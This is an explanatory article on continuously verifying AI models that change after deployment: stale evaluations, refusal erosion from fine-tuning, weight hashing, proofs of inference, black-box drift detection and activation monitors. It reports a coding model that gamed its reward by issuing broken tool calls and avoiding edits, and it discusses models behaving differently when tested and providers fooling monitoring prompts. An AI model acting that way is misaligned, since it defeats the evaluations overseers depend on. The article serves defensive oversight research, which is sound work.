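# Continuous verification of AI models that change after deployment

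## What continuous verification means and why it has been proposed

Continuous verification means checking a deployed AI model's safety properties throughout its use, and again whenever the model changes. Usually, a developer or an outside laboratory tests a model before release and writes a report, which is treated as current until the next release. But the report describes only the weights that were tested, meaning the numbers inside the neural network. If those weights change afterwards, users are relying on a model that nobody has tested.

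A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are numbers that set how strongly one unit of the network influences another. They start out random, and training adjusts them gradually until the network's outputs come close to what the developer wants. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and coding assistants, can have many billions of weights, which largely determine how it answers a given request.

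Developers can change the weights after the main training in several ways. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. An adapter adds a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news site Transformer, compares an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook and says a common kind needs about as much memory as one short phone video. Compression stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Any such change to a deployed model's weights is an update, and each resulting version is a variant.

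### Why an evaluation goes out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's January 2026 essay, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, makes a short, clear case for going beyond one-off tests. It describes the present life of a language model as a sequence: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The freezing step is easy to overlook, but because it fixes the weights, evaluators test the same model that the developer releases. A government institute can therefore test a model and write a report that stays accurate until the next release.

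The essay's running example is an invented coding assistant called CodeBot. Ordinarily, its developer would train it on code up to some date, freeze it, evaluate it and release it. Months later, the developer would gather feedback, then train and evaluate a second version. Under continual learning, the model keeps training while in use, so there is no separate second version. CodeBot's weights shift each time a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. After six months, they differ from the weights at one month and from those the evaluators tested.

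Changing a model's weights after deployment is different from a chatbot "remembering" a user's name, which it does by looking up stored text while its weights stay the same. Harmful stored text can be deleted, but nobody has a reliable way to delete a harmful pattern from weights.

Models that keep learning after deployment are commercially attractive. A frozen CodeBot trained in January has no information about a software library released in March, and it will repeat the same mistake on a customer's code however often the customer corrects it. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to overwrite old knowledge when it learns something new. This is also the main safety worry, because a model's learned refusals of dangerous requests are stored in the same weights as everything else, and an update can erase them too. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026),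 an experimental paper on this problem, argues that tests from before an update cannot guarantee good behaviour after it.

CodeBot's evaluation can go out of date in three ways. The first is capability drift, in which security researchers discuss software flaws with the assistant for legitimate reasons and it gets better at exploiting them, without anyone intending it. The second is refusal erosion. Users push back on refusals, many of them with good reasons, and a model that learns from user satisfaction gradually refuses less. The third is evaluation detection, in which the model learns to behave more cautiously whenever a conversation resembles a test. These are thought experiments, and the essay gives no measurements for them. Evaluation detection can also occur in a frozen model, but with continual learning it can first appear after testing has ended.

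Testing more often helps less than one might hope, because a model that learns from the test conversations may get better at passing without getting safer. Changes after deployment also make much of the paperwork of AI governance less reliable. A version name no longer identifies a single model, and the document describing the model's abilities goes out of date. If the model causes harm, investigators have to work out whether the original training or the later learning caused it.

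The essay offers four responses:

- **Drift bounds** would oblige a developer to keep the deployed model within some measurable distance of its evaluated state, and would trigger a new evaluation if it went further.
- **Update logging** would require detailed records of what the model learned in use.
- **Compartmentalisation** would separate stable parts of the network, which carry the safety behaviour, from changeable parts that learn.
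- **Continuous certification** would replace approval at one moment with ongoing monitoring that regulators can see in real time.

According to the essay, "none of these are fully developed", and the gaps are substantial. A drift bound needs a measure of distance that tracks safety, but a small change in the weights can produce a large change in behaviour. Logs are mostly useful after the event. Compartmentalisation requires a separation between "safety weights" and "capability weights" that, by the essay's account, current models lack.

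The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also suggests looking inside the network. If researchers had identified, say, the 50 internal features that produce refusals, they could check them after every batch of updates, perhaps catching damage before it appeared in the model's behaviour. The tools for this do not exist yet either, because current methods map the inside of a network that is not changing.

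### How far learning in deployment has come

According to the essay, continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models (the most capable ones) as of January 2026 and was still fairly far off. That is still roughly right for frontier models, but other circumstances have changed.

The nearest real counterpart to CodeBot is Composer, a coding model from Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor retrains Composer on its users' reactions. RL stands for reinforcement learning, in which outputs that earn high rewards become more likely and those that earn low rewards become less likely. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from conversations with the current model, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. Its engineers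 then test the new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, and release it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the retrained model's edits survived in the customer's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

Cursor had already reported short update cycles for an earlier model called Tab, which suggests code as the user types. The company said it needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step.

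Composer does not yet learn continually in the essay's sense, because each checkpoint stays frozen while it serves users and the next is tested before release. But the frozen period has shrunk from months to hours. If an outside evaluator took two weeks to produce a report, the company could release 67 newer checkpoints in that time. Jackson and colleagues list the company's own benchmark among the pre-release tests and don't mention a separate safety evaluation.

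The engineers do report drift of the kind the essay imagined. At first they discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Because a discarded example carried no penalty, Composer learned to issue broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if the engineers had not changed the reward, and they credit monitoring with catching the problem. Both cases resulted from ordinary optimisation against a slightly wrong reward, with no attacker involved.

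Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), who build methods for continual learning, argue in *In-Cell Learning* that losing certification limits its use in deployment more than computing time does. Benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact model file, and an ordinary update produces a different one.

Their method avoids this problem by exploiting rounding. A heavily compressed model stores each weight as one of sixteen codes, with a scale shared by a group of weights, so an interval of values rounds to the same code. The method changes each weight only within its interval. Rounding the updated weights again returns the released file, and subtracting the update restores the model that evaluators tested. On published models, the method added 83–99% of the facts in a collection.

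The updated model is still a different model, and Liu and colleagues do not claim that the old test results apply to it. In one sequence of updates, the score on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, dropped by 8.2 points after just the first batch of new material.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (November 2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, to its graded answers on practice problems and to a limited number of trial runs. The model changed its weights directly, without a training procedure. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points on 490 unseen mathematics problems. In five of the eight sessions that included a check on reserved problems, the model kept its original weights. Smaller models of the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them. This is still some way from lifelong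 learning, because each session began from the original weights.

This kind of edit still matters for verification because a check at the training pipeline would miss it. The pipeline is the natural place to check updates when they all come from there, but this edit needs only ordinary runs of the model and write access to the weights.

Fan and colleagues still describe normal practice as training a model once and freezing it. *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, in the applied AI newsletter Gradient Flow, gives much the same picture, with continual learning being introduced piece by piece. But frequent retraining already creates most of the difficulty, so the case for continuous verification does not depend on models that learn from every conversation.

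### What a test, a monitor and a proof can each conclude

Any check needs something definite to check. A property is a precise statement about a model's behaviour that can be true or false. "The assistant is safe" is too vague to count. A statement that does count is

f_w(x) ≤ 1.7 for every x in X,

where w stands for the weights, x for an input, X for a stated set of inputs and f_w(x) for the network's output. The smallest possible network will do as an illustration: a single weight that multiplies its input, so that f_w(x) = w·x, with X being all the numbers from 0 to 1.

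**Testing** runs the model on a sample of inputs and examines the outputs. Suppose an update has moved the weight to 1.8. The property is now false, because an input of 1 gives 1.8, but it fails only for inputs above about 0.944. Twenty test inputs picked at random would all pass about 32% of the time. One failed test proves that a property is false, but passed tests support only a statistical claim. For example, 1,000 independent tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Within that limit, a service that answers a million requests a day could still fail about 3,000 times daily. The limit also applies only if users send the same mix of inputs as the testers did.

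**Monitoring** means observing the running model and raising an alarm when something departs from what is expected. In the example, a monitor that compares every output with 1.7 catches the first violation when it happens. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* stresses the advantage that designers do not have to guess which inputs users will send, because real use supplies the test cases. But real inputs come without correct answers, so a monitor for a realistic task has to rely on a substitute, such as a measure of the network's uncertainty, and the substitute can be wrong. The absence of an alarm also provides no information about inputs that have not yet arrived.

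**Formal verification** proves mathematically that a property holds for every input in the stated set. With a weight of 1.5, the proof is that no input exceeds 1, so no output exceeds 1.5. This covers infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do. The stored result of such a proof is called a certificate.

The proof, however, depends on the weight, so an update can invalidate it. If the weight changes to 1.6, the property is still true, but the proof for 1.5 no longer establishes it, and somebody has to redo or adapt the proof. If the weight changes to 1.8, the property is false. The certificate also doesn't cover inputs outside X or show that 1.7 was a sensible limit. This last problem is especially serious for a language model, because nobody knows how to write "does not help to build a biological weapon" as a formula over all possible text.

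### The five steps of the layer

Together, these methods would form a permanent layer around a deployed model. They would run in a loop, because the final step, the response, may change the model.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the running model | The weights serving users, plus adapters, memory and tools | A fingerprint to compare with the tested version |
| Detect change | Old and new fingerprints; both versions' answers to a fixed set of requests | A record of what changed and by how much |
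| Monitor behaviour | Live inputs and outputs, sometimes the network's internal values | An alarm, or silence |
| Renew the proof | The new weights, the property, the old certificate | A new certificate, a counterexample, or no answer in the time allowed |
| Respond | Alarms, detected changes, failed or missing proofs | A decision to continue, restrict, roll back or evaluate again |

The complete loop is a proposal. Its parts come from different fields, and some are everyday engineering while others work only on small networks.

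Identification is one of the more routine parts of verification. A standard program can compute a short code, called a hash, from a file of weights, and changing even one digit of the file gives a different code. Deciding what this fingerprint should cover is harder. With in-cell learning, a hash of the released file would still match while users were talking to an updated model, so the fingerprint has to cover the separate update as well. Stored memories and tool policies can also alter behaviour while the weights stay the same, so the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends evaluating each accepted change in the configuration that will be deployed.

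A changed hash shows that something is different, but not whether the difference matters. To help assess that, *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, proposes a drift statistic, which is the probability that two consecutive versions of a system choose different outcomes for the same request. Outcomes are types of response, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a human. If 30 of 2,000 stored requests change outcome, the estimate is 0.015. Those 30 then need inspection, and some may be improvements. The statistic doesn't detect changes in the content of an answer, so a model that used to give correct medical advice and now gives wrong advice scores zero because it answered both times.

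Monitoring is already common, as the Composer case shows, though its quality varies. SE-ML's *Use an Independent Verification Layer for ML Outputs*, a guide to good engineering practice, sets an important design rule that the checking component must share no code or weights with the model it checks. Otherwise a single corrupted update could disable both.

Renewing the proof is the least mature step for large models, but it is the only one that yields a guarantee over every input in a set. The other steps can run without it, so the term "continuous verification" can mislead. A company might identify its model, compare versions, monitor traffic and roll back after an alert, and call this continuous verification. Its customers would be promised monitoring, but not that a given failure is impossible. A proof without monitoring is also incomplete, because it covers only one property of one set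 of weights and other things may go wrong in use.

Most of the methods for the response come from ordinary software engineering. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, recommends releasing updates in stages. In a shadow release, the new version processes real requests but users never see its answers. In a canary release, a small share of users gets the new version first. Automatic criteria, or gates, then accept the update or restore the previous version, which the developer must have kept. The survey acknowledges that stricter gates delay useful updates as well as harmful ones, and suggests strict gates for systems with high-impact tools and looser ones for assistants that can only read. At Composer's fastest pace, a gate that took a full day and handled one checkpoint at a time could check only about one checkpoint in five.

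## How deployed models change and how a change is detected

A release gate covers only changes that go through the release pipeline. A deployed model can also change in other ways, some of which do not alter its weights. The last column of the table shows whether each change would alter the hash of the released weight file.

| Change | What is different afterwards | Hash of the weight file |
|---|---|---|
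| Scheduled replacement | The whole model | Different |
| Fine-tuning by a customer | Some or all weights in the customer's copy | Different |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights | Same, unless someone merges the adapter into the file |
| Compression | The precision of the weights | Different |
| Continual learning | The weights, over and over | Usually different after each update |
| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions to the model | Same |
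| Retrieved documents and memory | The text that reaches the model along with a request | Same |
| Tools | The actions open to the model and the results it gets back | Same |
| Serving software and hardware | The routing of requests and the rounding of the arithmetic | Same |

A provider can replace a model without changing the name customers use to request it. In January 2026 Together AI, a company that hosts other developers' models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, an entirely different model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues measured a change at that endpoint (the address where customers' programs send requests) and found the explanation in the company's public changelog (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). Customers who hadn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model and receiving answers from the new one.

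Retraining on live use can change a model many times a day. According to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Cursor's Tab model handles over 400 million requests a day. With a retraining cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours, that is roughly 25 to 33 million requests between checkpoints. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. The engineers intended this change, but a detector that compares outputs would flag it just as it would flag an unintended one.

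Changes to the system around a model's weights have caused some of the more public failures. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) recounts three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran on X with a modified system prompt. The explanations given were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third. In the same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded the answers of its Claude models. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Checking the weight files would presumably not have revealed these problems.

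Passing the tests before release doesn't guarantee that a model will behave as intended. Jackson and colleagues credited monitoring, not the release tests, with catching Composer's tendency to avoid risky edits.

### How harmless training erodes refusals

An update can undo a model's safety behaviour even when its training data is harmless. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) measures this with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Two safety-trained models built on Llama 3 both started with a rate of 0%. After the researchers fine-tuned all the weights on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, the rate rose to 59.6% for one model and 85.7% for the other. Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3 reached 75.4% after the same fine-tuning. The trend was the same with Dolly, another collection of harmless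 instructions, and with models from the Qwen2.5 family.

The experimenters also tracked two ordinary abilities, using the datasets SciQ (science questions) and MUSE-News (news articles). Both got somewhat worse, but by much less than safety did. A release gate that uses only ordinary capability benchmarks could therefore let through an update that had removed most of the model's refusals.

Researchers have known for several years that training a model on harmless data can make it less safe. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model gave more harmful answers after training on Alpaca and Dolly. Training on grade-school mathematics problems had a similar effect on Llama 2. One group found that the most damaging harmless examples tended to contain lists, bullet points or mathematical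 formats, which screening for dangerous content would be unlikely to remove. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that training on film-review sentiment or program code also raises the attack success rate.

The damage varies between models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, compares two medical models with the general Qwen3 models from which their developers made them. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 at 8 billion weights and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion. But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a consistent safety improvement in one medical family, UltraMedical, and losses in three others. In a fifth family, MedGemma, the effect depended on the size of the model. Someone therefore has to test a fine-tuned model before assuming either that it is unsafe or that it has kept the base model's test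 results. The near-total collapses come from open models whose weights the experimenters retrained in full without trying to protect the refusals, and a careful developer would probably see smaller losses.

*Unforgotten Safety* treats these losses as a case of catastrophic forgetting. A toy network shows how forgetting can happen. Suppose the network computes a refusal score from two features of a request: x₁ is 1 if the user asks for instructions, and x₂ is 1 if the subject is dangerous. Otherwise they are 0. The score is

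w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

both weights are 1, and the network refuses whenever the score exceeds 1.5. A request for dangerous instructions scores 2, so the network refuses it. A request for harmless instructions scores 1 and gets an answer.

A customer now fine-tunes the network to be more forthcoming. The training examples are all harmless requests for instructions, each with a target score of 0. Training adjusts each weight according to its influence on the error. Since x₂ is 0 in every example, w₂ has no influence and stays at 1, while w₁ falls to 0. A request for dangerous instructions now scores 1, and the network answers it, although no training example contained anything dangerous.

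The network could have produced both behaviours with weights of 0 and 2, which give harmless instructions a score of 0 and dangerous ones a score of 2. Training didn't find these weights because it reduces the error only on the examples it receives. If the customer had used replay, which means including a few dangerous requests with their old target of 2, the network would have kept refusing such requests. Knowing which old examples to include is much harder in a real model, which has billions of weights and no labelled features.

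Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) demonstrate forgetting in *Provably Safe Model Updates* with a network that learns to separate coloured clusters of points, one pair of colours at a time. With standard training, the network loses the ability to separate earlier pairs as it learns later ones. They conclude that in safety-critical uses every update requires a complete re-evaluation unless there is some guarantee in advance, and that re-evaluation is often impractical because of cost, delay or missing data. Re-evaluating after an update also requires knowing that the update has happened.

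### Checking the weights and the machine that runs them

Anyone who holds the weights can check whether they have changed by comparing hashes, which takes little computation. A good cryptographic hash function makes it infeasible to construct two different files with the same hash, so matching hashes are very strong evidence that the files are identical.

Hashes can also show where a file has changed. Suppose an engineer cuts a weight file into 1,024 blocks and hashes each block, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one code remains. The codes form a Merkle tree, and the final code is its root. Altering one block changes its own code and the ten codes above it, including the root. The engineer can find the altered blocks by comparing the trees of two versions from the root down, without comparing the files in full. If only the blocks for certain layers differ,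 somebody has probably trained only those layers.

But a hash doesn't show how large a change is or whether it matters. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model and measured the straight-line distance between its old and new weights. One training step with an adapter moved the weights by 4.3 × 10⁻⁹, one ordinary step by 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and 256 ordinary steps by 3.5 × 10⁻³. The largest of these changes is about 800,000 times the smallest, but once the new weights are in the file, the hash fails to match in all three cases. Distance doesn't measure safety either. In the toy network, lowering w₁ by 1 caused the damage, but raising it by 1 would not have removed any refusals.

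A hash check also works only if someone hashes the file that is actually serving users. If the operator computes the hash, customers have to trust the operator's report. Attestation by secure hardware is meant to replace that trust with a chip's signature. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip. When software starts, the chip computes a hash of what it has loaded and signs the result, and the customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key. Secure boot also helps by letting a chip start only approved software, and confidential computing helps by shielding a running program and its data from the machine's owner.

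In a RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whether rival states could use chip-based checks to verify which models the other side runs. They think these checks could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of the methods they review, but they list serious gaps. Even if the system software were trustworthy, an inspector would need a way to establish which program and model are running, because the operator may be disguising them. A state would also have to trust the chip's supplier, or scan the chip's physical layout and compare it with the published design. Chips that fail such a check may need replacing.

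Current hardware may be good enough for many commercial contracts, because a commercial customer faces a less determined opponent than a hostile state. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that the customer still depends on the chip vendor's master keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking secrets through side channels such as its power use. The method also ties the operator to particular graphics chips, and Song notes that it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium.

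### Proving which model produced an answer

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need for a trusted chip. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code such as a Merkle root that identifies one exact set of weights. For each answer, the provider generates a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from the customer's prompt. The customer can check the proof without having the weights.

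Checking a computation can take less work than doing it. An old trick makes this possible for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work. Suppose someone claims that the product of matrices A and B is C. Rather than multiply A by B, the checker picks a random vector r, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times r. If C is wrong, the two results match for only a small fraction of the possible choices of r, so a false claim will almost certainly fail. For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication requires multiplying 125 billion pairs of numbers, while the check requires 75 million. Proofs of inference use a more complex related method, called sumcheck, together with the commitment, so that the checker doesn't need the matrices.

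The computational burden falls on the party that makes the proof. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on methods that need less computation, cites an earlier system that took about 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. Proving has since become much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports proving a run of 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, in 92.5 seconds on a single graphics card. The proof costs 6.4 cents at public rental prices.

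Generating a proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. A service with a million such requests a day would pay about $64,000 daily for proofs and need about 1,070 cards running around the clock. A proof for 4,096 tokens takes up 134.8 MiB, and checking one takes 19 seconds on a single processor core. This would be practical for an auditor who picks a few hundred answers at random, but not for a chatbot that attaches a proof to every reply.

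Sable also requires a change to the model. A proof needs one exact answer, but ordinary models calculate in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order can vary with the number of other customers' requests in the same batch. Solberg therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, and the provider has to serve that version. On a set of Wikipedia articles, its top choice of next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests. For verification, the whole-number version is a new variant, so results from the original don't automatically apply to it.

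Sable's proofs also leak information about the model's weights. Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights completely, which restricts Sable to models whose weights are already public. Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, hides the weights. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve as a defence against a routing service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who tampers with the reply.

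Solberg compares the two systems. FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. It proves about 111 tokens per second on one H100 chip, so a passage of 1,024 tokens takes about nine seconds of chip time. By default, each proof checks only the token that follows the passage. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser criterion than whether each token was the model's top choice. Neither setting checks random sampling, which most chatbots use to choose their words. According to Song, FlashProve's proving time is 71 to 93 times what an ordinary eight-chip installation needs to process the prompt. Sable's ratio uses a different baseline, so the two figures don't show which system is more efficient.

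Song's own proposal gives up complete coverage to avoid changing the model. The provider serves the usual floating-point version and records its intermediate results. Afterwards, it proves only a random selection of the calculations, each within a tolerance for rounding. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong and the proof covers k random pieces, at least one bad piece turns up with probability

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

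With σ at its default of one half and 105 pieces, a provider that skips at least half the work escapes detection with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even if the provider makes 2⁶⁴ attempts and submits the luckiest, Song puts its chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰. But a provider could skip just under half the work every time and pass. Lowering σ to one tenth multiplies the number of pieces, and roughly the computation needed for the proof, by 6.6. So far Song has made a proof for a complete model with 0.6 billion weights, far short of the large commercial services for which the method is intended. The proof took 450 seconds on a graphics card.

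The evidence can be much smaller if the checker is allowed to hold the weights. With *TOPLOC*, the provider attaches a compact fingerprint of the network's internal values, and the checker recomputes those values and compares them with the fingerprint. The comparison tolerates small differences caused by rounding. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 33 kilobytes for 4,096 tokens, roughly one four-thousandth the size of Sable's proof. In its developers' tests, *TOPLOC* detected every change of model, prompt or precision and raised no false alarms. It would suit a regulator that keeps a copy of the approved weights, but not a customer of a company that keeps its weights secret.

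All of these methods establish a model's identity. If an update removes the model's refusals and the provider commits to the updated weights, every proof will be valid, but the model will still give harmful answers. A proof of inference is useful for safety only if someone has evaluated the committed version.

### Detecting a change from outside

Most customers get neither weights nor proofs. They can only send requests through an API, the interface through which programs use a model, and read the responses. They can repeat fixed prompts and compare the answers, but these can differ even when the model hasn't changed, because models normally choose among likely tokens at random and rounding makes even the underlying probabilities fluctuate. Comparing benchmark scores instead requires a lot of text. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because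 it cost $5 a day.

Chauvin and colleagues get by with almost no text by using token probabilities, which some services return on request. Their method, logprob tracking, sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output along with the log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the most likely candidates. After several repetitions, the program averages the log-probability of each candidate. It then compares an earlier and a later period with the statistic

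S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where n is the number of candidate tokens, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the earlier and later averages for token i.

The program uses a permutation test to judge whether S is larger than ordinary fluctuation would produce. It pools the samples from both periods, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recomputes S. If only 1% of the random splits give a value as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

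The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a changed model yields a larger statistic than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Logprob tracking reached 0.915, compared with 0.670 for a comparison of longer written answers and 0.878 for a set of 100 algebra questions. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with logprob tracking, $146 with the written answers and $332 with the algebra questions. Adapters trained for only a few steps were hard to detect with any method, which fits how little they change the weights.

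The researchers also monitored 189 live endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, whose users might have expected the version they requested to stay the same. When the researchers asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they could not share details and two did not answer. Without confirmation, nobody can calculate how many of the 37 were false alarms. To limit false alarms, the researchers flagged a change only when the statistic exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations.

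Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities at all. The follow-up method by Chauvin and colleagues, called B3IT, needs only the visible output. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are practically tied as the model's first choice. A model gives every candidate token i a score zᵢ, and converts the scores into probabilities by

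pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ),

where τ is the temperature, a setting that many services let customers choose. Suppose two tokens are tied and an update raises the score of one by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities move from 50–50 to about 51–49, and it would take thousands of samples to notice. At 0.01, they move to about 99–1, which a handful of samples will show. If one token had led the other by a full point to begin with, it would win practically every time both before and after the update, and the change would be invisible. The researchers prove the general result. As the temperature approaches zero, a small change in the weights becomes undetectable from a prompt with a clear winner, while from a tied prompt it becomes ever easier to detect, for almost every direction of change.

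Finding tied prompts takes no inside knowledge. The program sends very short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. It then samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. Each later check takes three new samples per prompt, or 15 requests in total.

On altered versions of nine open models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The best other method that uses only visible output reached 0.61 for the same money and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Even for a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUC was 0.87. That is impressive sensitivity, but in about one in eight pairs of a changed and an unchanged model, the unchanged one would get the higher score for suspected change.

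The false-alarm rate of a live monitor depends on how often it checks. If two tokens are equally likely, three new samples all come out the same a quarter of the time, even though nothing has changed. This happens on all five prompts at once in about one of every 1,024 checks. An hourly monitor makes 8,760 checks a year, so an alarm triggered by that pattern would go off eight or nine times a year for each unchanged endpoint. The researchers therefore counted a change only if the difference lasted at least four days. This delays detection, which is awkward for a service that releases several versions a day. Anytime-valid tests, whose false-alarm rate holds however often the monitor checks, handle repeated checking more systematically.

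Using this rule, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, including Together AI's switch to Ministral. However, B3IT doesn't work on every endpoint. In a larger survey of 131 endpoints, they found usable prompts for 78%. On two others, the service hid the model's reasoning, so they couldn't see the first token it produced.

A change is harder to detect when it affects only some requests. A provider might send one request in ten to a cheaper model, perhaps only at busy times. A check of 15 requests would have about a 21% chance of missing the substitute. *API-TAIL* (2026) tests for this kind of substitution with 200 queries per audit. In four test set-ups with Qwen and Gemma models, it detected a 10% substitution 33%, 69%, 89% and 100% of the time. Its highest false-alarm rate on an unchanged endpoint was 6.9%.

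Like a hash, these tests can't identify the cause of a difference. Logprob tracking reacts to a new graphics chip as well as to new weights, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest using it as a cheap first alarm that triggers a fuller investigation. They also acknowledge that a provider could recognise the monitoring prompts and keep answering them with the old model. A one-letter prompt sent every hour isn't hard to recognise, and longer, more varied prompts would be harder to recognise but would reduce the savings. Providers can also obstruct the method without meaning to cheat. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token checks there.

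## Monitoring a running model for anomalies

Hashes, proofs of inference and repeated prompts can reveal that a model has changed, but not whether it is misbehaving. A model can also start to fail without changing, for instance when users send it a new kind of request. An operator has to observe the model while it runs to notice such failures.

### What a monitor can observe

A monitor can check the inputs, the values inside the network, the outputs, or trends over many outputs.

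Inputs need monitoring because a neural network produces an answer whatever it receives. A classifier trained to recognize ten kinds of object will label a photograph of a brick wall as one of those ten, perhaps with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection is the search for inputs that differ substantially from the training data.

Output monitors often compare a network's output with a written rule. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) tested one on a network that detects pedestrians in a driving simulator. The rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult scenarios, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the rule 31 times without any error message. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the network confidently labelled a pedestrian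 as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian a statue. But a monitor on the road could apply this rule only if some other source established that the object was a pedestrian.

Some failures show only over many steps. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor for AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a long series of actions, that flags those that keep cycling through the same states. On runs of the coding agent SWE-agent, a strict threshold gave no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of the failures. A looser one caught 85.2%, and 86.4% of its alarms were correct. These figures probably make the monitor look more useful than it is, because the paper reports a lift of only 1.02 for its main rule on these runs. Lift usually compares a detector's alarms with runs picked at random. If it does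 here, most of the runs failed, and those the rule flagged were only about 2% more likely to have failed than runs picked at random.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for undeclared training by measuring the electric current a graphics chip draws. In a one-day test, its main detector caught all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised no false alarms while the chip was only generating text. Such a check might reveal that a supposedly frozen model was still learning.

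### How an activation monitor works

An activation is the number that one unit of a network produces for a given input. The simplest activation monitor stores the normal range of each unit. Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026), in *RangeAD*, build theirs in four steps:

1. Run the network on trusted data and record the activations of the chosen units.
2. Store a lower and an upper limit for each unit, usually leaving out the most extreme 1% or 0.1% of values at each end.
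3. For each new input, count the units whose activations fall outside their limits.
4. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a threshold, such as 10% of the units.

Suppose three units have ranges of 0.2 to 3.1, −1.0 to 0.8, and 0 to 5.0. A new input produces 2.7, 1.4 and 6.2. The last two values are outside their ranges, so the input scores 2.

The method adds very little computation because the network already computes the activations. On 12 tabular datasets, scoring took about 2 milliseconds. The average AUC, the probability that an anomalous input scores higher than a normal one, was at least 0.79. The most accurate competing method reached 0.76 and was roughly 100 times slower.

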